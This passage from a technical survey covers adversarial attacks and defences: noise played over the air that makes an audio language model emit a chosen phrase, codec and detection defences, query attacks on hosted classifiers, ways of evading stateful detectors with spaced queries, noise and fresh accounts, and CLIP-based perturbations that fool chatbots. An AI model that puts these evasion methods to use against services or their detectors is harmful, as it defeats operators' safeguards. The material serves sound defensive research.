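In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues looked for short bursts of noise that would make Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, produce a chosen phrase such as "Hey Qwen". They had full access to the model's weights. The noise worked every time when they supplied it as a file, but never when they played it through a laptop and recorded it on an iPhone.

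They then applied expectation over transformation, altering the noise at random during the optimisation. Random time shifts didn't help, either alone or combined with background noise. Time shifts combined with random gaps in the frequencies raised the success rate to 70%, and all three changes together raised it to 100%. They didn't need to model the particular room, laptop or phone. Telling the language model to ignore background noise didn't stop the attack.

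Next, they tried transformations that they had left out of the optimisation:

| Transformation before the model | Success from a file | Success after playback and recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by a fifth | 100% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |
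| EnCodec compression at 12 kilobits per second or less | 0% | 0% |

The attack worked after either playback through the air or a change in the file's sample rate, but failed when the two were combined. Playback seems to leave the attack little tolerance for further distortion, so a defender could benefit from adding a mild transformation to a channel that is already difficult for the attacker.

The zeros are much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the defence. Sadasivan and colleagues found that shifting the sound in time defeated attacks unless they had been optimised with time shifts. They expect the same to hold for other transformations, but did not test an attack optimised against noise reduction or EnCodec.

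### Neural codecs

EnCodec is a neural codec. Its encoder turns sound into a series of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, and each further codebook approximates the error left by the ones before it. A decoder then rebuilds the sound. The number of codebooks is the codec's depth. Greater depth preserves more of the fine detail in the speech, but also more of the attacker's changes. Like JPEG, a codec can belong to the channel or the input layer, depending on where it runs.

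*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three such codecs in front of two speech recognisers, at depths from 2 to 32. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Whisper, one of the recognisers, had a rate of 5.3% on unaltered speech. The table gives Whisper's rate under attack. The budget is the largest change allowed to any value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

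| Codec | Attacker ignores the codec, budget 0.001 | Attacker uses BPDA and EOT, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, depth 6 | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, depth 6 | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, depth 32 | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The word error rate without a codec was 38.5% at the smaller budget and 76.8% at the larger. The neural codecs did much better than the two conventional codecs, MP3 and Opus. MP3 and Opus raised the error rate of the other recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, from 10.1% to about 17% at the smaller budget, because such heavy compression damages the speech. Intermediate depths often worked best against an attacker who ignored the codec.

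A tester should be suspicious of the right-hand column, where an attacker who knew about the neural codec and had five times the budget caused fewer errors than one who ignored it. This happened because BPDA treats the codec as if it passed sound through unchanged, which gives a poor gradient for choosing among codebook entries.

Prescott and colleagues replaced that choice, during the attack only, with a weighted average of all the entries:

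wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖r − eₖ‖² / τ)

Here r is the vector to approximate, eⱼ is an entry in the codebook and wⱼ is its weight. The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest entry dominates. If a codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1, the real codec turns both 0.40 and 0.45 into 0, so the attacker sees no effect from the change. With τ = 1, the weighted averages are 0.45 and 0.475, so the attacker can see that an increase moves the output towards 1. The attack lowers τ as it proceeds so that the average approaches the codec's real choice.

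This attack caused many more errors at shallow and intermediate depths, and largely removed the advantage of intermediate depths. Tuning the codec's depth against the weaker attacks would therefore have helped a defender little. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ, so a better-tuned attack might cause even more errors.

### Detection by transformation

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects adversarial sounds instead of cleaning them. It transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a transformation, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ by more than a threshold. Adversarial sounds are fragile, so the transformation tends to change their transcripts, while ordinary speech usually gives nearly the same text both times.

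WaveGuard tested five transformations. Three were simple: reducing the sample rate and restoring it, rounding the values, and filtering the frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description of speech. Mel inversion used the strength of frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear them, and linear predictive coding (LPC) used a rule that predicts each value from earlier ones. Against attackers unaware of WaveGuard, detection accuracy ranged from 83% to 100%.

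An attacker who knows about the detector has to make both transcripts match the target phrase, so the adaptive attack minimised the sum of the two losses. It eventually reduced detection accuracy to 50% for every transformation, no better than guessing on an equal mix of attacks and ordinary speech. The size of the perturbation needed varied greatly between transformations.

| Transformation | Detection of an unaware targeted attack | Perturbation needed to defeat detection, relative to no defence |
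|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 1.1 times |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 2.7 times |
| Lower sample rate | 100% | 4.2 times |
| LPC | 100% | 27 times |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 30 times |

The perturbation used against Mel inversion and LPC was about 30 dB louder than the one used against the undefended recogniser, and was plainly audible. When the perturbation was limited to a quarter of the maximum size allowed in that attack, the two defences were still correct in 84% and 72.5% of cases. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack than pictures because both transcripts have to match the target at every moment, whereas an attack on a picture has to produce only one wrong label.

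The result for LPC also depended on the attacker's gradient. With standard BPDA, the attack failed even with perturbations of up to half the full sound scale. It succeeded only after Hussain and colleagues wrote a version of LPC with a usable gradient. The factors of 27 and 30 describe the best attack so far, and a further improvement could reduce them.

This protection adds fairly little delay. On an ordinary processor, Mel inversion took 0.57 seconds per recording and LPC took 0.78, compared with 2.54 seconds for the recogniser. The second transcription doubles the recogniser's work but can run alongside the first.

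### The cost of modelling a room

An attacker who has never seen the target's room can prepare for many rooms at once. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) describes a sound optimised over more than 700 simulated rooms, with random time shifts and a filter that imitated a loudspeaker and microphone. The optimisation also penalised the parts of the perturbation that a listener would hear. The attack took 11.5 hours to generate, and the model transcribed exactly the intended words in four of ten plays. Without the simulated rooms, generation took 1.1 hours and the attack never succeeded.

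The 40% figure is rough because it comes from only ten playings, but the word error rates also suggest that simulating rooms helps the attack. Measured against the attacker's phrase, they were 9% with the simulated rooms and 87% without. Modelling the rooms took about ten times as much computing time, but the attacker does this computation once and can play the same sound in many places. If each playing has an independent 40% chance of success, four playings have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

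An attacker can reuse existing room measurements instead of visiting or simulating rooms. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect speakers' privacy, draws on 615 measured room responses from two existing collections. Each response records how a room changes a sound between its source and the microphone.

Hiding the attack is harder. Protopopov found that the number of optimisation steps grew exponentially as he made the perturbation less audible, and he stopped while people could still hear it as noise. Playing an audible sound four times gives people nearby four chances to notice it, so repetition may be harder than the amount of computation suggests.

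It is easier for an attacker to disrupt a transcript than to control what it says. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 7.45% for recordings of ordinary speech played through a loudspeaker and 78.23% for recordings of adversarial speech. The phones faced the loudspeaker and the volume was constant, which favours the attacker. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which hides spoken instructions beneath a user's speech, reports that the attack's success rate fell gradually as the sound arrived from a wider angle. A directional microphone might therefore make the attack harder, even if the attacker has modelled the room.

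Once the attacker models the channel, most of the protection from secrecy disappears, and the extra computing is manageable. The attacker still needs a louder or stronger signal, has to accept more failures, and must keep measuring a radio link that changes. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that even attacks designed around room echoes frequently weaken in realistic conditions. It also finds that recordings and synthetic voices generally survive playback better than small perturbations, though playback can make signs of synthesis easier to detect. Someone trying to pass a voice check may therefore prefer a cloned voice, because a channel that scrambles small perturbations offers little protection against it.

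## Query counts against hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the channel much more than anyone controls a room or a radio link. It decides how many inputs each customer may send, how much of each answer to return and when to refuse service. The attacker can set every pixel of an input exactly but has no access to the weights and must send a query for each answer.

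### Attacks that use confidence scores

Many services return a confidence score for each possible label, and a score-based attack uses these scores to estimate the gradient. In the simplest version, the attacker changes one input value slightly, measures how much the score changes, and repeats this for every value. Each gradient takes 3,073 queries for the small picture with 3,072 values, and about 150,000 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

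An attack called NES changes all the values at once, in n random directions uᵢ:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/nσ) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Here L is the loss and σ is the size of the change. Directions that raise the loss most get the most weight in the sum. The estimate is noisy, but PGD can tolerate many errors because it uses only the sign of each value. The Square Attack changes random squares of the picture by the full budget, without estimating a gradient, and keeps each change that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer.

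### Attacks that use labels alone

A decision-based attack needs only the label the model returns. The attacker starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as a very noisy copy of the original, and searches the straight line between that picture and the original for the class boundary. Each query halves the remaining segment, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

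The attacker then moves along the boundary towards the original picture. The Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps those that bring the picture closer while the label stays wrong. HopSkipJump first tries many small random changes around the boundary point. It averages them according to which side of the boundary they land on to estimate the most direct way across.

A successful ℓ∞ perturbation often changes every value by the full budget, so newer attacks only have to choose a plus or a minus for each value. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pattern derived, without queries, from the picture's own frequencies, and then flips the signs of whole blocks.

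Forcing a particular label is harder, because the attacker first has to find a direction that leads to that class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the direction from a picture of the target class. On ImageNet, such a direction reached the class only about 10% of the time, so the method also crops, rotates and recolours the picture, and tests each variant with one query.

| Attack | Answers used | Attacker's goal | Queries | Success rate | Source |
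|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | Scores | Chosen label | About 900 | Not reported | Feng and colleagues |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | Scores | Any wrong label | Up to 2,500 | 98.4% | Fu and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Any wrong label | 30,000–35,000 | Not reported | Lee and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Any wrong label | 20,000–24,000 | Not reported | Lee and colleagues |
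| Sign flipping, ImageNet | Labels | Any wrong label | Up to 1,000 (median 36) | 97.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| GuidedRay, ImageNet | Labels | Chosen label | Up to 5,000 | 40.2% | Yuan and colleagues |

The figures come from *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), and the two papers on sign flipping. All the figures are for undefended models, but the budgets differ.

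According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is about right, and may even be too high, for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Liu and colleagues succeeded on 75% to 100% of pictures against four commercial image-labelling services, with an average of about 20 queries. The NIST figure is too low for an attacker who needs a particular label. GuidedRay's targeted success rate was 40.2%, and that required a perturbation budget of 0.2, a fifth of the whole colour scale. Having 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised the rate to 77.4%. When any wrong label would do, the same method reached 93.9% with a budget of 0.03.

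### Withholding or distorting the scores

The simplest defence is to return only the label, which rules out score-based attacks. When the alternative was HopSkipJump, this could multiply the attacker's queries many times over. It helps much less against a label-only attack that needs a median of 36 queries. It also deprives honest customers of scores they may use to decide which cases a person should check.

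Rounding scores is a milder defence than withholding them, and it mainly makes each query less informative. If a service rounds to two decimal places, an input change that moves a score from 0.912 to 0.914 appears to do nothing, because both are reported as 0.91. The attacker can still make larger changes until the reported score moves.

A service can also report misleading scores while keeping the label correct. In a score-based attack, the attacker tries to reduce the margin between the top score and the next. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the reported margin therefore makes the model more confident of the right answer, but an attacker who works this out can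 raise the reported margin instead. A later version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches to mislead both kinds of attacker. Fu and colleagues found that an attacker could beat it by changing direction whenever progress stopped, which cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Their own Dashed Line Defense makes the reported margin jump between two lines. If u is the distance of the true margin above the start of its interval, τ the interval's length and h a constant, the two possible reports are

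upper: start + hτ + (1 − h)u

lower: start + hτ − hu

The defence cuts each interval into narrow strips that use the upper and lower lines alternately. With τ = 6, h = 0.3 and 50 strips, it reports a true margin of 3.0 as 3.9 and one of 2.8 as 0.96. An attacker trying to reduce the margin accepts the step from 3.0 to 2.8 and then gets stuck, because 2.6 is reported as 1.02 and 2.5 as 3.55. An attacker who instead seeks higher reported margins would accept the move from 2.8 to 2.5, but would then prefer 3.0, which is further from success.

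The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet after up to 2,500 queries of the Square Attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Attacker's search rule | No defence | AAA | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only lower margins | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Change direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept worse results (simulated annealing) | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

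With the new defence, accuracy fell no lower than 60.9% on this model, and 66.3% and 81.4% on two others. However, the search rule that did best against the defence is a poor attack in general, since it left even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. A rule designed more carefully for the dashed lines might well do better.

Distorted scores also give no protection against an attacker who ignores them. Fu and colleagues say their defence has no effect on label-only attacks. The sign-flipping attack achieved its 97.5% success rate on ImageNet with the same budget of 0.05, though against a different classifier. At best, distortion makes returning scores about as safe as returning labels alone, while still giving honest customers a rough idea of the model's confidence.

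### Detecting runs of similar queries

Most query attacks submit many slightly different versions of one picture, which few honest customers do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed watching for this pattern. A stateful detector stores a compact description of each query and compares new queries with the stored ones. Their detector kept a separate history for each account and closed the account when its queries were too alike, so an attacker could continue from a new account.

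*Blacklight* (2020) removed this weakness by comparing queries across all accounts. It rounds pixel values coarsely, converts many short runs of pixels into hashes (short codes that match only if the rounded pixels do) and keeps 50 of them as the picture's fingerprint. If half of a new query's hashes match those of an earlier one, the service refuses to answer. No attack succeeded in the original tests. The system deletes its stored fingerprints about once a day, but its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

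Feng and colleagues broke the defence in 2023 by learning from its refusals. Their method first sends queries with varying amounts of random change to find how different two pictures must be to avoid a refusal. It then spaces the attack's queries at least that far apart, and draws a replacement whenever the service refuses one. On CIFAR-10, NES's success rate rose from 0% to 99%, using an average of 1,540 queries instead of about 900. On ImageNet it reached 100%, with 10,551 queries.

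Making the detector stricter, by raising the required proportion of differing hashes from 0.5 to 0.7, still let every attack succeed more than 63% of the time. It also increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, so a service with a million honest queries a day would refuse 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. The adapted Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time when Blacklight was combined with another detector. Sending random labels instead of refusals would hide the information that refusals reveal, but an honest customer who submitted the same picture twice could then get a wrong answer.

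False alarms are much more common when honest queries resemble each other. Lee and colleagues mixed attacks on ImageNet pictures with stills from fixed cameras, and Blacklight's false-positive rate averaged 42%. Their own detector adds a second check, which cut the rate to 6%. Once it has at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the model's confidence in the first query's label depends on earlier scores. This dependence tends to appear in attacks, where the attacker bases each query on previous answers, but not in camera stills. The detector caught essentially all the attacks, after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

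They also report that two attacks adapted with Feng and colleagues' method never succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weak evidence of security. The same two attacks also failed every time in their tests against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98%, so the new tests probably used a weaker version. The tests also left out NES and the Square Attack, which had been among the most effective.

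Attacks that need very few queries are a more basic problem for any such detector. One version of the sign-flipping attack fooled an ImageNet classifier on 37% of pictures within ten queries, and the new detector needs 15. Attackers can also disguise their queries with noise. Adding noise to the sign-flipping attack cut Blacklight's detection rate from about 77% to zero and raised the attack's success rate within 100 queries from 24.5% to 43%. Noise usually makes an attack less efficient, but here it helped because the service no longer cut most attempts short.

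### The price in accounts

If a service closes each account after 50 flagged queries, an attacker needs one account for every 50 flagged queries, rounded up. An attack that takes 1,000 queries, all of them flagged, needs 20 accounts.

Feng and colleagues give a typical price of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The table uses the higher price and assumes each new account costs the attacker $5.

| Attack | Queries | Share flagged | Accounts | Total cost |
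|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 1,000 | 100% | 20 | $101.50 |
| Disguised, with twice as many queries | 2,000 | 10% | 4 | $23.00 |
| Needs few queries | 36 | 100% | 1 | $5.05 |
| Needs a chosen label | 5,000 | 100% | 100 | $507.50 |

Accounts make up most of the cost, so disguising the queries saves money even if it doubles their number. A defender can therefore gain more by making accounts expensive, for example by checking a phone number or payment card, than by charging more per query. If accounts cost $100 each, the undisguised attack costs about $2,000, but the attack with 36 queries costs only about $100.

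The example is close to what Feng and colleagues found when they attacked the original account-closing detector. On average, the Square Attack needed two accounts, NES needed 18 and HopSkipJump needed 21. These figures include one account used to discover how the service reacts. Closing accounts sooner would raise these numbers but also shut out many more honest customers. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) adds that such defences assume that the operator can trace queries to one person through an account or network address, and that attackers rarely work together.

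A rate limit counts every query, so disguising queries doesn't get around it. With a limit of 100 a day, an attacker who needs only 36 queries can finish on the first day. NES would need 106 days on one account, or six days on twenty, to send the 10,551 queries it took to get past Blacklight on ImageNet. Detection and a rate limit work better together, because avoiding detection takes extra queries and the limit spreads those queries over more days.

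### Attacks that need no queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a substitute model and can avoid querying the target until that input is ready. NIST notes that some attackers train the substitute on the target's answers, which requires queries, while others combine several existing models and don't need to query the target.

The usual difficulty is finding a substitute that resembles the target. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, got round this with a single public model, CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions. Their attacker needs only a list of the labels the target might give and a public set of other pictures. The method works as follows:

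1. Use CLIP to represent the target label, the other labels and the public pictures as vectors.
2. Add one shared perturbation to the pictures, and rotate, shift, rescale and partly cover them at random.
3. Adjust the perturbation so that it moves the pictures' vectors towards the target label and away from the others.

The random changes keep the perturbation from depending too closely on features specific to CLIP. Without them, the success rate on ImageNet classifiers fell from 63–85% to under 12%. Optimising one perturbation takes 5,000 steps with 64 pictures each. The attacker can then add it to any number of pictures.

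With a budget of 32/255, the perturbation produced the chosen label on an average of 96.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and on 67% of ImageNet pictures. People can usually see a change of that size. At 16/255, which people mostly couldn't see, the reported success rate was 53% to 84% on four image-search services and 54% to 80% on three chatbots of the time. These rates use a generous definition of success, which includes search results that were only similar to the target and chatbot answers that named both the real object and the false one. GPT-4o, for example, gave the false label alone 16% of the time.

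Robust training protected models much better. Xu and colleagues tried the same perturbation on 13 CIFAR-10 models built with adversarial training or related methods, using a budget of 32/255, four times the one typically used to train such models. It produced the chosen label on only about 15% to 30% of pictures, and the models still labelled 56% to 64% of the altered pictures correctly.

An attacker can also combine a transfer attack with queries. Starting a label-only attack from the CLIP perturbation cut the average number of queries on ImageNet from 10,522 to 2,350. If every query is flagged and each account lasts for 50 queries, the attacker needs 47 accounts instead of 211.

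Controls on the query interface therefore delay an attacker most when the attacker needs a particular label and has no good substitute model. The delay is longer if the model is robust. Adversarial training cut GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 5.7% after 5,000 queries. It helped less against the sign-flipping attack, which can settle for any wrong label and still succeeded on about half of the pictures against a robust ImageNet model within 1,000 queries. These controls can hardly stop an attacker who needs only a few dozen queries, and they don't protect against one who has the weights or whose transfer attack works on the first attempt.

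## Benchmark tests of adversarial training

Adversarial training still protects a model when the attacker has its weights, unlike controls on the query interface. Researchers have also tested it more uniformly than most other defences, using the same images, perturbation budgets and attacks for hundreds of models.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small, where the worst case is the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

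min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over training examples x with labels y, and δ is the attacker's change. The defender approximates the inner maximum with PGD. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows:

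1. Take a batch of 1,024 pictures and move every colour value by a random amount of up to 8/255.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on each picture, with a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures and its gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights to reduce it.
4. Discard the altered pictures, because the next update needs new ones.

Ten steps of 2/255 total 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255 from any random start. In the third step, the defender can treat the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights would change the worst case. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this if PGD has found the true maximum, because the gradient at that point is then also the gradient of the worst-case loss.

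The artificial task from the trade-off theorem, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows how adversarial training changes what a model learns. Ordinary training gives the weak features positive weights because they help on average. In adversarial training, the attacker changes each weak feature's shift from +0.05 to −0.05, so any positive weight on a weak feature raises the loss, and training removes that weight. The strong feature still contributes 0.9 after the attack, so it keeps its weight.

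With ten attack steps, each update takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one, but Bartoldson and colleagues put the actual computation at nine times that of an ordinary step. The multiple is probably below eleven because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights. If running the network, passing the gradient back to the picture and computing the weights' gradients each take one unit of work, an ordinary step takes three units and an attack step takes two. Ten attack steps and an update then take 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary step. The variant of the method that Bartoldson and colleagues used also has to process the unaltered pictures, which adds to the work.

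### TRADES

That variant is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from the fact that a model can fail under attack for two reasons. It may misclassify the original picture, or it may classify the original correctly but change its answer within the budget. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

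The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, p is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the attack changes that list. The constant β sets the balance between accuracy and stability.

Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a cat picture and 0.6 after the attack, with "dog" as the only alternative. Its ordinary loss is 0.11 and its divergence is 0.23. A second model gives "cat" 0.7 both times, for a loss of 0.36 and a divergence of zero. With β = 1, the first model has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the first model's total rises to 1.24 while the second's stays at 0.36, so training favours the steadier second model.

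On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% on CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues' original method has 44.04% with the same network architecture. TRADES is therefore nine points more accurate under attack, but about two points less accurate on unaltered pictures (84.92% against 87.14%). The original method did better when Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They got 26.17% with the original method and 24.90% with TRADES.

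### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

A defender can avoid most of the extra computation by making the adversarial examples with a single FGSM step, which takes two gradient calculations per update instead of eleven. "Free" adversarial training saves computation by using each backward pass to change both the picture and the weights. RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 43.21% for one-step training and 41.47% for free training, close to the original method's 44.04%. The one-step model used a smaller network.

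One-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand the single-step attack but becomes much weaker against PGD. FGSM moves every value by the full budget, so with ε = 8/255 the training examples may contain changes of 8/255 but hardly any of 4/255. The model can then reduce its training loss by bending its decision boundary around the points FGSM reaches, while remaining vulnerable between them. PGD reaches those vulnerable points because it takes smaller steps. The usual sign is that accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises while accuracy against PGD collapses.

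Xu and colleagues encountered this problem on ImageNet. One of their models had a robust accuracy of only 19.32% after one-step training, compared with 36.90% after two-step training. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was similar in both cases, at 68.24% and 69.96%, so a defender who tested only those pictures would hardly have noticed the failure. Four other models in the same comparison reached 31% to 37% robust accuracy with one-step training, which makes the failure hard to predict. A defender can watch for it by running a short PGD attack at intervals during training. Adding a second attack step raises the number of gradients per update from two to three, still far below the eleven needed for ten-step training, and many recent ImageNet models use two or three steps.

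### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so two defences are comparable only if the testers attacked both in the same way. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked one adversarially trained network in several ways, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD with 20 steps, 47.51% under PGD with 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

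A weak test can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Adding a module called CAS, which suppresses suspicious internal signals, raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 49.12% to 50.02% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.40%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, none of which needs tuning by the tester, and counts a picture as robust only if the model withstands all of them:

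- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. It raises the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-T aims at the most likely wrong classes one at a time and uses a loss based on the gaps between scores. The ordinary loss can have almost no gradient when a model is extremely confident. The second loss avoids this problem because multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.
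- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that reaches each wrong class, and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- The Square Attack, familiar from the attacks on hosted models, uses only the scores and so works even if the gradients mislead.

RobustBench applies this test to every model it ranks. It fixes the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The maintainers started RobustBench because more than 3,000 papers had appeared on the subject and it was unclear which defences worked. With a common test, teams could no longer choose a convenient attack, and researchers could see whether a new method improved on the last one.

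AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so a designer can tune a defence to it, deliberately or not. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by its lowest known score. For example, adaptive attacks lowered the score of a model with a component based on differential equations from 71.28% to 64.20%, and that of a model that keeps only the strongest signals in each network layer from 18.50% to 7.40%.

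The maintainers also exclude models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that act at random, and models that run an optimisation for each input, because a standard attack would make them look more robust than they are. This rules out random resizing and diffusion purification. Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard partly because of these exclusions, so its position there isn't evidence that it beat the excluded defences.

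### The leading models

The table follows RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking over time.

| Training method | Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Original PGD training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, extra data | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
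| Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most of the gains in robustness since TRADES have come with larger networks and more training images. The best model now also classifies more unaltered images correctly than the early robust models did, so the gains haven't come from accepting ever lower accuracy on such images.

MeanSparse takes Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and adds an operation that removes small fluctuations in its internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the leader's score. An adaptive attack that used APGD, with BPDA to get a gradient through that operation, reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

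*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) ranks Xu and colleagues' model first on ImageNet. It classifies 78.62% of unaltered pictures correctly and 59.68% under attack. Before adversarial training, they add a stage in which they hide 75% of each picture's patches, attack the visible ones and train the network to rebuild the original picture. This teaches it to ignore the perturbation. Each pass takes relatively little compute because the network processes only a quarter of the patches.

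Their lead of 0.12 points over the previous best model, which scored 59.56%, is not meaningful. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 pictures, so the lead amounts to six pictures, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. Scores also vary between tests. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 62.3% under AutoAttack for a RobustBench network with the same architecture as these two models.

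*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) has a much clearer lead on ImageNet. It reports 71.0% accuracy under attack, using a model with a billion parameters and about a billion training images. CIFAR-100 remains much harder than either benchmark. RobustBench's leading model there scores 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

### Scaling laws and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

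Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, but E doesn't change with either. In one version of the formula, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones, so more realistic pictures lower both E and the loss above it.

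The formula gives the best way to split a given amount of computation between network size and training data. With good synthetic pictures, both should grow at about the same rate, so a defender with 100 times the computation should make the network about 9 times larger and use about 11 times as many pictures. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters, which scored about one point higher. A smaller network also takes less computation to answer each query. According to the formula, a defender can halve the network from its best size and keep the same loss with only about 10% more training computation.

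Their best model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that a defender would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people, roughly a billion times as many. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. At the same speed, one GPU would take about four weeks to perform 10²¹ operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data.

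To find out why, they had three people and GPT-4 label the altered versions of the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had made their best model misclassify. The people later labelled the originals and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

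Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original subject. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. For example, an attack changed one picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's from 90.46% to 96.46%.

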